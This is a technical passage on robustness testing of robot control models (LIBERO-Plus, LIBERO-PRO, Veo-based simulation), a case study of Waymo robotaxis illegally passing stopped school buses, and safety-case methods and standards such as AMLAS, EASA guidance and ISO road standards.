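| Layout | Extra objects, or a moved or rotated target | 1,525 |

They generated 500 cases for each factor in each suite, 14,000 in all. Then they removed the cases that all or most of their baseline models solved, and balanced the rest. This filter removes cases that are too easy but leaves in any that are impossible.

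The severity levels are based on the results of running four models on every case. Level 1 contains the cases that all four solved, and level 5 those that none did. The levels therefore reflect the weaknesses of those four models, not the size of the change. *Leap-VLA* (2026) reports that a newer model succeeded in 80.4% of level 1 cases and 53.3% of level 5 cases, so many level 5 cases were not especially hard for that model.

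The next table shows success rates, in per cent, before and after each change. They come from the tests run before the filtering. OpenVLA-OFT is an improved version of OpenVLA, an open-source VLA model. The π0 models come from the company Physical Intelligence.

| Change | OpenVLA-OFT | Same, without wrist camera | π0 | π0-FAST | UniVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.1 | 95.3 | 94.2 | 85.5 | 95.2 |
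| Camera | 59.7 | 16.8 | 15.8 | 66.4 | 4.3 |
| Starting pose | 37.2 | 43.7 | 6.6 | 24.8 | 50.3 |
| Wording | 81.5 | 73.2 | 61.0 | 63.3 | 71.8 |
| Lighting | 85.8 | 68.2 | 79.6 | 73.0 | 59.1 |
| Background | 92.4 | 92.5 | 78.5 | 67.7 | 80.0 |
| Image noise | 76.7 | 51.4 | 79.4 | 75.8 | 25.3 |
| Layout | 77.1 | 72.3 | 70.4 | 70.3 | 34.3 |

Changing one factor at a time helps to explain these failures. The first two columns differ mainly in the wrist camera, which keeps its usual view when the main camera moves, and that difference accounts for 43 percentage points. When Fei and colleagues blacked out only the main camera, three models still completed between 43% and 67% of their tasks. They also tested two kinds of layout change separately. Adding objects had little effect on several models, but moving the target made those models fail far more often.

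The ranking of the factors is less informative because it depends on the perturbation budget. Fei and colleagues call their changes modest, but a camera 75° from its usual position produces a very different image. A smaller camera shift and harsher lighting could have reversed the ranking.

### Swapped objects and new tasks

LIBERO-PRO has fewer variants than LIBERO-Plus but runs each one more times. Zhou and colleagues change the objects' appearance or positions, the wording of the instruction, the task, or the surroundings, and run each variant from 50 starting states. The standard position test swaps the objects' places, and the task test gives the robot a new goal in a familiar scene.

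Several 2026 reports use the same test set. *An Action Is Worth One Patch* (2026) presents the model PatchWAM, *HABILIS Brain 0* (2026) presents another VLA model, and *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (2026) tests a model that reasons before it acts. In *RageVLA*, Singh and Kanjilal (2026) trained a small model on rearranged scenes. The table gives success rates in per cent, averaged over the four suites.

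| Model | Appearance | Position | Wording | Task | Surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 93 | 0 | 97 | 0 | 68 |
| π0.5 | 96 | 21 | 96 | 1 | 53 |
| PatchWAM | 81 | 9 | 97 | 5 | – |
| HABILIS | 72 | 18 | 93 | 21 | – |
| Reasoning model | 60 | 58 | 73 | 57 | – |
| RageVLA, smaller version | 72 | 59 | 93 | 52 | 86 |

An average over these columns can hide which changes make a model fail. OpenVLA never succeeds after objects swap places or the task changes, yet it averages 52% because a memorised movement still works when only the appearance or wording is different. The reasoning model averages 62% over the first four columns, only nine points more than π0.5, but its failures are spread quite differently across them.

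The near-zero scores in the task column may partly result from a flaw in the benchmark's software. Singh and Kanjilal found that it takes the instruction from the name of the task file, which stays the same when the task changes. A tester who runs the software unmodified therefore gives the robot the old instruction but scores it on the new goal. When an independent tester used the correct instruction, π0.5's success rate rose from 4% to 26%. Nobody knows which instruction the robots received for each published score.

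They also checked an additional LIBERO-PRO test, which moves the target object by 7 to 35 cm in five steps. At 35 cm in one direction, the object was beyond the arm's reach in five of ten tasks. In the other direction, the basket was placed off the table in four tasks, and one file would not load. Failures in these cases are therefore not evidence about the controller.

The smaller shifts are more informative. For shifts in one direction, π0.5 succeeded in 91% of runs at 7 cm, 60% at 14 cm and 11% at 28 cm. RageVLA still succeeded in 87% at 28 cm. It had trained on about 133,000 simulated demonstrations, most of them with every object in a new place, and it receives a list of the objects' positions as well as the images. When Singh and Kanjilal shuffled the positions in that list but left the images alone, RageVLA's success rate fell from 97% to 22%, so it was using the positions rather than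 replaying a path. But they changed the training data and the inputs together, so the comparison with π0.5 doesn't show which change helped more.

*LIBERO-Pro2.0*, a successor from October 2026, has a much more thorough validity check. It describes six rounds of human review, in which the researchers ran π0.5 twice on each of 1,648 cases and watched the videos, more than 82 hours in total. They corrected faulty cases and dropped those they could not make valid.

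### Whether the models read their instructions

The small effect of rewording could mean that a model can interpret many phrasings, or that it ignores the instruction. Zhou and colleagues replaced the instruction to put the salad dressing in the basket with a string of random letters, and the robot made nearly the same movements as before. When they restored the instruction and removed the bottle, the robot closed its gripper on empty air where the bottle usually stood. These examples come from single tasks and don't establish a failure rate.

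Fei and colleagues tested the same idea more systematically. OpenVLA-OFT did about as well on LIBERO-Object with a blank instruction as with the original one. When they changed the instruction to name a different object in the scene and changed the goal to match, success fell almost to zero. The robots usually carried out the original task, as when one that was told to fetch the butter picked up the alphabet soup.

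The results in LIBERO-Plus contradict its conclusion that models tend to ignore instructions completely. With reworded instructions, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 99.0% of LIBERO-Object cases but only 53.2% of LIBERO-Goal cases. All ten LIBERO-Goal tasks start from the same scene, so the model needs the instruction to tell them apart. It seems to have learned to use the instruction only where the picture didn't already identify the task, as one would expect from behaviour cloning.

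### When two things change at once

A robot in a new kitchen faces a new camera angle, new lighting and a new background together. If a model succeeds at rate s₀ with no changes, and at s₁ and s₂ with one change each, and the two changes do their damage independently, then its rate with both should be

s₁₂ = s₁ · s₂ / s₀

Fei and colleagues tested OpenVLA-OFT on 15 pairs of changes, with 2,000 trials for each pair. The success rate was 57.3% with only the camera changed and 85.8% with only the background changed. With s₀ at 97.1%, the formula predicts 50.6% for both changes together, but the measured rate was 37.7%. Success rates for all 15 pairs were 3 to 13 percentage points below the prediction, and the interaction was statistically significant for 12 of them.

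A factor that looks nearly harmless alone can therefore have a large effect when combined with others. A new background lowered the model's success rate by 11 points with the camera in its usual place and by 20 points after the camera had moved. Even without such interactions, the formula would predict only about 9% success if all six tested factors changed together.

Seven factors, each either absent or at one of five strengths, give 6⁷ combinations, or about 280,000 per task, which is too many to test. Testers can instead sample combinations at random, as Fremont and colleagues did with their six runway parameters, but they then have to work out which factor caused a failure.

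The timing of a change also matters. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* includes 22 changes made before the robot starts and 20 made while it is working. One model, LingBot-VA, succeeded in 57% of runs when the target location for the object was changed before the run, but in 29% when it was moved during the run. Camera changes showed the reverse pattern, with 6% success when they were made before the run and 61% when they were made during it. Across 17 models, changes during the run lowered success by an average of 26.5 percentage points.

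### Training on the test

LIBERO-Plus and the program that generates its cases are both public. Fei and colleagues used the program to make more than 20,000 new demonstrations and trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on them. They kept the new cases distinct from the test cases, but some differed only slightly, such as by 5° in camera angle. The model's score rose from 67.9% to 79.5% on LIBERO-Plus overall and from 55.6% to 92.8% on the camera cases.

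Most of that gain did not carry over to another test. The retrained model scored 59.2% on the changes that *LIBERO-Pro2.0* makes before a run, and its predecessor scored 59.3%. On changes made during a run, they scored 63.8% and 64.3%, respectively. This comparison uses only eight tasks, but it suggests that the model had learned to handle little beyond the kinds of change in LIBERO-Plus.

Under the official LIBERO-Plus rule, which *DIVA* (2026) sets out, a model may train only on the standard LIBERO demonstrations, not on the altered cases. Some researchers enforce this in their comparisons. *X-World* (2026), for example, leaves out the retrained OpenVLA-OFT. But developers can still try many designs and publish the one that scores best, which also fits a model to the test. LIBERO-Plus is a fixed set, unlike an adaptive adversary retrained against each new model.

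RageVLA is a borderline case. Singh and Kanjilal never used LIBERO-PRO's files, but they knew that models failed when objects moved, and they trained theirs on moved objects. That is a sensible way to fix a real weakness, but it makes a good position score less surprising. Their training data did not vary the objects' colours or textures, and RageVLA fell furthest behind OpenVLA when objects' appearance changed. In that test on LIBERO-10, it succeeded in 45% of runs, compared with 81% for OpenVLA.

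Scores on LIBERO-Plus have risen quickly, even among models whose developers report not training them on its cases. The table includes results from *RoboSeed* (2026), *MachEmbodied-U0* (2026) and *ΔWAM* (2026).

| Model | LIBERO | LIBERO-Plus |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT (2025) | 97.1% | 69.6% |
| X-World (October 2026) | 98.5% | 76.5% |
| ABot-M0, as retrained for RoboSeed (October 2026) | 96.8% | 80.0% |
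| MachEmbodied-U0 (September 2026) | 99.0% | 82.5% |
| ΔWAM (October 2026) | 98.2% | 87.8% |
| CogACT2 (November 2026) | 99.4% | 94.6% |

The totals still don't show where a model is weak. MachEmbodied-U0 succeeded in 97.6% of the lighting cases but 70.2% of the camera cases. X-World scored 41 points higher than OpenVLA-OFT on starting poses but 16 points lower on image noise.

CogACT2 scored 94.6% on LIBERO-Plus, which leaves little room for the benchmark to separate future models. It scored 63.2% on four of LIBERO-PRO's changes and 26.5% on RoboDojo, a harder simulated benchmark. Small differences between published LIBERO-PRO scores mean little, because published scores for the same model vary. Liang and colleagues list π0.5 at 58.6%, while others list it at 53%.

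How hard swapped objects are to handle depends on the controller. In *ASPIRE* (2026), a language model writes a program for each task and debugs it in practice runs. Programs written by Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded in 99.2% of runs on the LIBERO-Goal tasks with changed positions, compared with 38% for π0.5. Writing them took an average of 51 minutes and $18 per task. The programs also use depth measurements and object outlines, so the comparison with π0.5 isn't like-for-like.

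### Test scenes from a video model

Every LIBERO test takes place in a physics simulator, where somebody must build each object and describe how it moves. This is hard for cloth, liquids and people. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Gemini Robotics Team, Google DeepMind, 2025) replaces the physics simulator with Veo, a video-generation model. The team trained Veo further on robot recordings to predict the next camera images from the current ones and the robot's planned poses. The controller reacts to the predicted images, and the loop continues for eight seconds. People watch the video and judge whether the robot succeeded.

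To make a new test scene, the team writes a description of a change, such as a different object on the table. An image-editing model makes that change to a real photograph from the overhead camera, and a version of Veo generates the views from the other three cameras.

The team checked the predictions against more than 1,600 trials on a real two-armed robot. They began with eight versions of a controller and 80 combinations of familiar scene and instruction. To measure how well the simulator ranked the versions, they used

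MMRV = (1/n) Σᵢ maxⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| · [i and j in the wrong order]

where Rᵢ is version i's real success rate and the bracket is 1 if the simulator puts the pair in the wrong order and 0 otherwise. A score of zero means a perfect ranking, and confusing two nearly equal versions costs little. The team reports an accurate ranking and a strong correlation with real success rates. But the predicted rates were too low, so the simulator can help a developer choose between versions but can't give a failure rate.

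They then edited the scenes by adding a coloured cloth, a small or large soft toy, or an unfamiliar object to pick up, and rebuilt those scenes with real props. For the best controller, the simulator correctly predicted that the toys would have the least effect and the unfamiliar object the most. The MMRV was 0.06 and the correlation was 0.86, but with only four kinds of change, an approximate 95% interval for the correlation runs from below zero to almost 1. In the videos, the robot also reached for a banana when told to pick up a pink brush, a kind of failure also seen in LIBERO.

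The most useful application may be the search for unsafe behaviour, which is dangerous to test on a real robot. The team generated scenes that contained a hazard and an ambiguous request, then used a language model to keep only those where both the picture and the words were needed to judge what was safe. The robot touched a person's hand when asked to grab a red block quickly, and closed a laptop on a pair of scissors when asked to close it. The team reproduced both behaviours on the real robot with props, and presents them as examples, not as a measure of how often the robot behaves unsafely.

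Veo's videos also contain errors. In one, an object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling another. Contact with small objects is hard to generate correctly, and the eight-second limit rules out longer tasks. Repeating an unsafe run with real props can expose a false alarm, but this check misses any danger that didn't appear in the video.

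## Waymo's robotaxis and stopped school buses

Two changes to a robot arm's surroundings can harm its performance more together than their separate effects predict. Two parts of a program can interact in the same way, and in autumn 2025 such an interaction made Waymo's driverless taxis drive past stopped school buses. The cars were in public service, so the evidence comes from regulators' files, cameras on the buses and the company's statements rather than a planned experiment.

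When an American school bus stops for children, its driver switches on flashing red lights and swings out a stop sign. Other drivers must stop and wait until the signals are off.

### A new prediction method and an older feature

Waymo explained the fault in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. Its cars already had a feature to keep them from holding up priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses. If the system classified a car as blocking one, it moved the car on. A software release of 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet by mid-September, changed how the system predicts other road users' intentions. After the change, the system sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking that bus or another priority vehicle. The car then drove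 on while the school bus's lights were still flashing.

The earliest case Waymo traced to this fault happened on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then drove on before the stop arm had retracted. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes an incident in Atlanta on the same day. A car came out of a side street on the bus's right, stopped, then drove around the front of the bus and down its left side, close to children who were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, and the regulator thought it very likely that similar incidents had already happened.

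The Atlanta report prompted the Austin Independent School District (Austin ISD), in Texas, to review footage from its own bus cameras. According to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*, the district found violations that none of its bus drivers had reported. In *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), the district told Waymo that it had counted 19 violations by 20 November, an average of 1.5 a week. In one, the car drove on while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road.

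### How two sound parts fail together

An invented example shows how each part could have passed its own test. Suppose engineers compare a new prediction method with the old one on 10,000 recorded situations, 20 of which involve a stopped school bus. The old method makes 500 wrong predictions, including one that a stopped school bus will pull away. The new method makes only 400, but 15 of them involve stopped school buses. The engineers approve the new method because it makes a fifth fewer errors overall.

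The test of the older feature puts the car in the way of a bus that is trying to leave, and the car moves aside every time. With both parts installed, the car drives past 15 of the 20 stopped school buses.

The test of the older feature relies on the system being right when it predicts that a bus is about to leave. The old prediction method was reliable enough around school buses, though perhaps no one had written this down as a requirement. The new method wasn't, and neither test checked whether these predictions were right.

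Engineers can write down what each part assumes about the others and test those assumptions, or they can test the parts together. Both take a lot of work. A system with 50 features has 1,225 pairs to check, and some faults appear only when three features interact or when the street is unusual.

### The fix of November 2025

In October, Waymo's engineers noticed that its cars were passing stopped buses more often, found the cause and wrote a correction. On 30 October a company safety committee decided to release it outside the normal schedule, and the cars received it between 5 and 17 November. The recall report says that validation succeeded before the release but doesn't describe the validation.

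After the correction, the system prioritises staying stopped for a bus with active signals over getting out of the way. This is sensible because the rule should hold even when a prediction is wrong. But it can work only if the car recognises that the signals are on.

Waymo filed the recall of 3,067 vehicles on 10 December. The recall documented a change that the whole fleet already had, so no car went back to a workshop.

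Austin ISD had by then concluded that the fix didn't work, because five of the 19 violations it had recorded came after Waymo said in a letter of 5 November that updates were in place. Those five are weak evidence, because the last of the 19 happened on 14 November, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*, and some cars didn't get the new software until 17 November. The December violations are much stronger evidence. On 1 December, a Waymo car passed a bus whose red lights had been flashing for nearly a minute.

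The recall report may also explain only some of the failures. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, so at least seven of Austin's 19 violations either had another cause or had not yet been matched to this one. Koopman, who has worked on the safety of self-driving cars for about 30 years, argues from the videos in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* that many of the cars never visibly stopped or even slowed down. The fault makes a waiting car set off too early, so it can't explain why a car would fail to stop at all. If he is right, the fix could have worked as intended and left the other causes in place.

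It is also unclear whether the trouble began with the August release. Waymo says this particular behaviour began then, but Atlanta's schools told Education Week (2026) that they had recorded nine violations since May 2025. If any of those came before August, the cars already had some other difficulty with school buses.

### Seven buses in a car park

In early December the Austin district offered Waymo its buses and a car park for further tests. Kris Hafezizadeh, who runs the district's transport, described the tests in School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. He said Waymo brought two cars, the district supplied seven buses from different makers, and district staff spent four hours doing whatever Waymo asked. "The unfortunate part is, after that, they had another two or three violations," Hafezizadeh said. By mid-January 2026 the district's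 count of violations had reached 24.

Waymo described the session as collecting data on light patterns and conditions. The session suggests that Waymo was still short of examples of what bus signals look like, a month after it had validated a fix that depends on recognising them. Parked buses can supply plenty of variety in lights and bodywork, but not oncoming traffic or crossing children. The later violations don't show that the data were useless, because Waymo may not have built the data into its software by then.

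Around this time, Waymo told an Austin television station that it had seen "material improvement" since the November update. It isn't clear from the district's figures whether it had. The district counted five violations in the eight weeks after the last cars received the fix. If schools were closed for three of those weeks, the old rate of 1.5 a week would have produced seven or eight. At that rate, there would still be about a one in four chance of five or fewer. Waymo can judge the change better because it can count how often its cars met a stopped bus and behaved correctly.

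### A wrong answer from a remote worker

On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car encountered a school bus that was picking up children on East Oltorf Street in Austin. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal body that investigates accidents and makes recommendations but doesn't regulate, described the incident in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

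The incident happened in daylight and clear weather, and the bus had its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. The Waymo car, coming the other way, was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent a question to one of the company's remote assistance workers: "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed before the worker, in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car then drove past the bus with the arms still out, and a car behind it followed. Nobody was hurt. The NTSB's account is preliminary, and the board was still investigating the school bus incidents in November 2026.

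The August fault doesn't explain this. The car had stopped correctly, but its software was uncertain about what was in front of it, so the new order of priorities did not help. For a few seconds the worker was effectively part of the controller, because the worker's answer determined what the car did next. The driving software would have passed if tested alone, with a correct answer supplied automatically.

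Suppose the cars request help at one stopped bus in 20, and workers wrongly answer that the signals are off in one case out of 50. Workers will then wrongly release a car at one bus in 1,000, however well the software drives. The real rate could be higher than the workers' average error rate suggests, because the cars presumably request help with the views that are hardest to read. There is a good case for requiring more than one person's answer before the car moves, because wrongly saying the signals are on delays an empty taxi by only a minute, while wrongly saying they are off sends it past children.

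NHTSA had raised the subject almost six weeks earlier. Its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), sent to Waymo on 3 December, asked about the role of remote assistance and the criteria by which a car or a worker decides that the car may pass a stopped bus. It also asked how many times each car had encountered a stopped bus, a number needed to calculate a failure rate from a list of violations.

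### The recall query and Waymo's replies

Austin's count rose slowly after mid-January. The Texas Tribune reported 25 tickets by early March, and the NTSB added another incident, from 25 March, to its investigation.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. A recall query examines whether a remedy was adequate. It is not a finding that the remedy failed, but it can lead the regulator to demand a wider recall. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports NHTSA's statement that most of the incidents it identified happened after Waymo had finished installing the fix. The agency will also look for the causes of those later incidents. The total number of incidents is confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

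NHTSA's statement that most of the incidents came after the fix shows that the November update did not end the problem, but it is compatible with a real improvement. About 13 school weeks passed between the start of term in August 2025 and the completion of the fix, and about 35 more passed before the query opened. If NHTSA's count covers that whole period, an unchanged weekly rate would put nearly three-quarters of the incidents after the fix. A bare majority would mean that the rate had fallen by more than half, although the size of the fleet also affects these figures.

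Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements around school buses and had received no citations since March. Nobody outside the company has confirmed this, but if true, it would be strong evidence of improvement. At Austin's old rate, the roughly 20 school weeks between the end of March and the query would have produced about 30 citations. By the rule of three, none in 20 weeks puts the rate below 0.15 a week, a tenth of what it was. However, the claim counts only citations, so it leaves out incidents that no camera or police officer caught and any others that didn't lead to a ticket.

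Any improvement can't be attributed entirely to the November fix either. Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, told a Senate hearing that the company was studying each incident and developing further fixes, some of which were already in its software, The Verge reported.

Waymo also says that its cars have 12 times fewer crashes that injure pedestrians than human drivers do, and it refused the Austin district's request to keep them off the roads while children were travelling to and from school. The refusal is defensible, because if the taxis are that much safer than the cars that would replace them, withdrawing them for eight hours a day could lead to more injuries than it prevents.

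But an average over all driving is very weak evidence about one uncommon situation. The absence of collisions at school buses isn't much stronger evidence, because after 24 passes in Austin without one, the chance of a collision on each pass could still be as high as 12%.

Koopman compares violations with fleet size, which is less favorable to Waymo. Waymo had about 200 cars in Austin, so its 24 violations equal 12% of its fleet, compared with roughly 1% for the city's other cars. This overstates the gap, because a robotaxi is on the road for much of the day. NHTSA's figures of two million miles a week and about 2,000 cars imply 1,000 miles a week per car, perhaps four times what a private car covers. Adjusting for mileage would reduce the difference from twelvefold to about threefold. This rough estimate does not support the idea that the robotaxis were better than people at handling stopped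 school buses.

Koopman wanted Waymo to treat stopped school buses as outside its operating domain until it could show that it had solved the problem. Waymo would then have kept its cars away from the buses, for instance by avoiding known stops when children use them. The cars would still have encountered some buses, so they would also have needed a safe way to stop and wait.

### Tests that could have caught the failures

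Waymo's test sets are not public, so nobody outside the company can say which of the following tests it ran. The sorting below is an inference from the published accounts.

| Failure | Test that could have caught it | What the test would have needed |
|---|---|---|
| Car unsure whether the signals are on | Set of bus images | Many makes of bus, light patterns, angles and kinds of daylight |
| Car waits for the bus, then sets off too early | Closed-loop scenario | A bus that stays stopped for a minute or more |
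| New release fails where the old one did not | Regression test | The same bus scenarios run on both releases |
| Remote worker gives the wrong answer | Test that includes the worker | The real staff, screen and question |

The set of images is the cheapest of these tests, but it would probably have missed the August fault. The car had already begun to yield to the bus, so it could have labelled every image correctly and still driven on. Open-loop tests in general have this weakness, and the Atlanta incident shows another form of it. Waymo says in NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show* that the lights and stop sign were not visible from the driveway its car was leaving. If so, images taken from that spot would contain no signal to recognise. The lights on the front of the bus might come into view only once the car moved, as it would in a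 closed-loop test.

The closed-loop scenario also needs a pass rule that requires the car to stay behind the bus until the stop arm folds in. If a run counts as a success once the car has stopped, a car with the August fault will often pass. The simulation has to last long enough for the car to break the rule.

A regression test repeats old cases on new software and flags any that used to pass and now fail. Its chance of catching a school bus fault depends on how many of the cases involve a stopped school bus. If the August fault appeared at one bus in 50, a set with five independently chosen bus scenarios would have missed it 90% of the time, and a 95% chance of catching it would have required about 150 scenarios. A search could do better than a fixed list. Lee and colleagues simulated two aircraft systems side by side and searched for encounters in which only one of them failed. The same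 method would work with two releases of a driving system.

Mileage is a poor substitute for such a test. Waymo's cars had passed 100 million miles by July 2025, the month before the release. Koopman points out in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that if the failures were new, the cars had driven those miles on different software, so the mileage did not predict how the new version would behave around school buses.

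To test the remote workers, Waymo could mix recorded questions with known answers into their normal work and count the mistakes. The recordings would have to include difficult cases like the one on East Oltorf Street, where other cars were passing the bus, which might have suggested that its signals were off.

The cars that Koopman says never slowed down don't fit any row of the table yet. They may have failed to recognise the signals, or recognised them and driven on for some other reason, and the bus cameras' footage doesn't show which. NHTSA has asked Waymo for video of each incident alongside the car's planned path and its predictions for the vehicles around it, which should help show what happened.

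## What safety standards accept as evidence

Waymo's recall report did not describe the tests behind its school bus fix, so outsiders could not judge them. A safety case makes such judgements possible. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) defines a safety case as a clear, defensible argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Regulations and standards for nuclear power, medical devices and air traffic control already require safety cases.

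The argument is a tree with a claim at the top, such as "the car does not pass stopped school buses". Engineers split this claim into smaller ones until each is narrow enough for a test, a proof or an inspection to support. Here the smaller claims might be that the car recognises the signals, that it stays stopped until they are off, and that remote workers answer its questions correctly. The engineers also write down their assumptions. A reviewer can then look for weak evidence or missing claims. Before a remote worker in Austin wrongly sent a car past a bus, a case without the claim about remote workers might have looked complete.

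### The six stages of AMLAS

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is a University of York method for building the part of a safety case that covers a trained model.

| Stage | Work | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | Give the component its share of the system's safety requirements, without assuming any particular technology | Descriptions of the component, system and environment |
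| 2. Requirements | Turn these into measurable limits on performance and robustness | Expert review, or simulation of a system that meets the limits |
| 3. Data | Specify and collect three sets: development, internal test and verification data | Checks of relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance |
| 4. Learning | Train candidate models and choose one | Development log, internal test results |
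| 5. Verification | Test the chosen model on the verification data | Test results, and proofs where possible |
| 6. Deployment | Install the model on its real hardware and plan how to monitor it | Integration tests, log of assumptions |

The developers may use the internal test data as often as they like, but the verification data come from a separate process and are used only after the developers have declared the model ready. Repeated testing on the same data can make a model look better than it is. Suppose the developers train 50 versions of a stop sign detector, each of which misses 5% of signs, and test them all on the same 1,000 images. If the versions make their mistakes on different images, the best one will appear to miss only about 3.5% by chance, but it would still miss about 5% of signs in fresh images.

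Verification data must be accurate and relevant but need not be balanced or complete. Paterson and colleagues want testers to collect them with an "adversarial mindset" and to over-represent realistic cases that are likely to cause trouble. This produces an adversarial test set, so a controller's score on it does not estimate its failure rate in use.

In AMLAS, passing a robustness test supports only the claim that the model stays within a stated performance limit over a stated range of conditions. The safety case needs separate evidence that the range matches the operating domain and that the test platform resembles the real one. Awadid and Robert, in *On Assessing ML Model Robustness*, describe a robustness requirement as the largest tolerable change in the model's behaviour at a given strength of disturbance, such as a 3-percentage-point fall in accuracy when images are 20% darker. If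 the model narrowly fails, their process lets testers weaken the disturbance until it passes. This is a good way to find the model's limit, but it doesn't meet the original requirement. If the model passes only up to 15% darker, the safety case must show that images in use never exceed that limit, or that the machine does something safe when they do.

### From a missed stop sign to a test set

Paterson and colleagues illustrate the method with a detector that finds stop signs in camera images. The hazard is that the car misses a sign and enters a junction at speed. Engineers first decide how many missed signs per 1,000 miles are acceptable, perhaps by comparison with a careful and competent driver. They also estimate how many signs the car will meet. Because the camera takes many images of each sign, they can then set a requirement per image. In the example, the detector must find the sign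 in 95% of images taken within 80 m of it. It may report a sign that isn't there in fewer than 1% of images, and it must place real ones within 1.2 m of their true position.

Stage 2 combines these into one requirement, that the detector's mean average precision must be at least 0.90. This standard score combines the share of signs found, the share of detections that are correct, and how well the detector's boxes fit the signs. To meet the robustness requirement, the score must stay at or above 0.90 across four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of ambient light, obstruction and damage to the sign.

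That gives 4³ × 3³ = 1,728 combinations. The data requirement is for images of every combination that can really occur, so 100 images of each could mean 172,800 in all. *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components* (Sahu and Carlan, 2024) uses a less demanding measure, k-projection coverage, which counts combinations of only k features at a time. With k = 2 there are 183 pairs of conditions, and a few dozen well-chosen images could include them all. But those images might not include a partly hidden sign in fog and poor light, a combination of three conditions. Paterson and colleagues add that combination to their verification set because it is known to be difficult. Where testers can't obtain real photographs of such a case, they alter existing ones.

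They also increase simulated fog until the score drops below 0.90, which in their illustration happens at a strength of 0.5. If fog in the operating domain is normally weaker than that, the safety case can include the claim that the detector is robust to fog.

A detector that passes every test may still not meet the original requirements. For example, one that finds 90% of signs with perfect boxes and no false alarms has a mean average precision of 0.90, which meets the stage 2 requirement but not the original requirement of 95%. Paterson and colleagues recognise this danger and say developers must justify the threshold against the original requirements, but they list the choice of precise measures as an open question.

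A detector could also meet the 95% figure despite a serious fault. If the figure is an average over all images, the detector could find 19 of every 20 signs in all their images and the twentieth in none. The car would then drive through one stop sign in 20. A separate limit on the share of signs missed in all their images would exclude such a detector.

The fog result depends on how closely the simulated fog resembles real fog, and a proof of robustness covers only fog added to the images in the verification set. The car's computer may store the network's parameters less precisely than the computer used for training, so testers must repeat the verification on the final hardware. The argument also assumes that the engineers identified the right hazards. When another team applied AMLAS to a system that helps diagnose prostate cancer, clinical use revealed that the system could correctly report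 cancer but mark too little of the diseased tissue, a hazard missing from the design analysis.

Teams have also applied AMLAS to emergency braking for pedestrians and to a wildfire alarm. These applications are evidence that the method is workable, but not that components approved using it fail less often. AMLAS was designed for supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, and Paterson and colleagues say it still needs adapting for reinforcement learning.

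### Aviation and road standards in late 2026

AMLAS is a voluntary method. The documents below come from regulators and standards bodies and differ in legal force. EASA is the European Union Aviation Safety Agency.

| Document | Status in December 2026 | Test coverage | Robustness | Unknown hazards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper on machine learning | Issue 02 published, Issue 03 proposed | The whole operating domain | Small input errors, adverse conditions and adversarial cases | Tests on inputs unlike the training data |
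| EASA rule proposal 2025-07 | Proposed in November 2025 | Builds on Issue 02 | Builds on Issue 02 | Builds on Issue 02 |
| ARP6983/ED-324 (aviation) | Draft | Requirements on data and performance, set from the system level | Performance thresholds | Limits on where a model may be used |
| ISO/PAS 8800 (road) | Published in 2024 | Data and tests traced to the component's safety requirements | Limits set by the developer | Monitoring after release |
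| ISO 21448 (road) | Published in 2022 | Known hazardous scenarios, plus a search for new ones | Conditions that expose a weakness in the design | Evidence that the remaining risk is acceptably low |
| UN Regulation 157 (automated lane keeping) | In force since 2021 | Set manoeuvres, on a track and on the road | Crashes that a careful driver could avoid | Audit of the maker's safety process, reports from use |

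The concept paper has the most explicit rules on adversarial tests. EASA asks applicants to show that a model is stable under small input fluctuations, such as sensor noise, throughout its operating domain. They must also test it in adverse conditions such as snow and fog, on inputs unlike its training data, and on "adversarial" cases, which EASA defines as cases that don't follow from the written requirements but may affect the model's behaviour. This definition is useful because tests derived from requirements can't reveal what the requirements left out, such as the runway crossing that made TaxiNet fail. But the objectives set no perturbation budget or number of cases, so an applicant could meet their wording with a weak search.

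EASA suggests that developers could add the adversarial inputs they find to the training data. It also warns that retraining after a poor test result may invalidate the test set, in which case the applicant needs a new, independent one. KataGo's losses to newly trained opponents support that warning.

Coverage is harder to demonstrate. According to *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026), EASA wants evidence that the operating domain contains no safety gaps, and suggests dividing it into small boxes and checking each one. Splitting each of six parameters into ten ranges gives a million boxes. Doing the same with 20 parameters gives 10²⁰, and testing each box once would take about 3 million years at a million tests a second.

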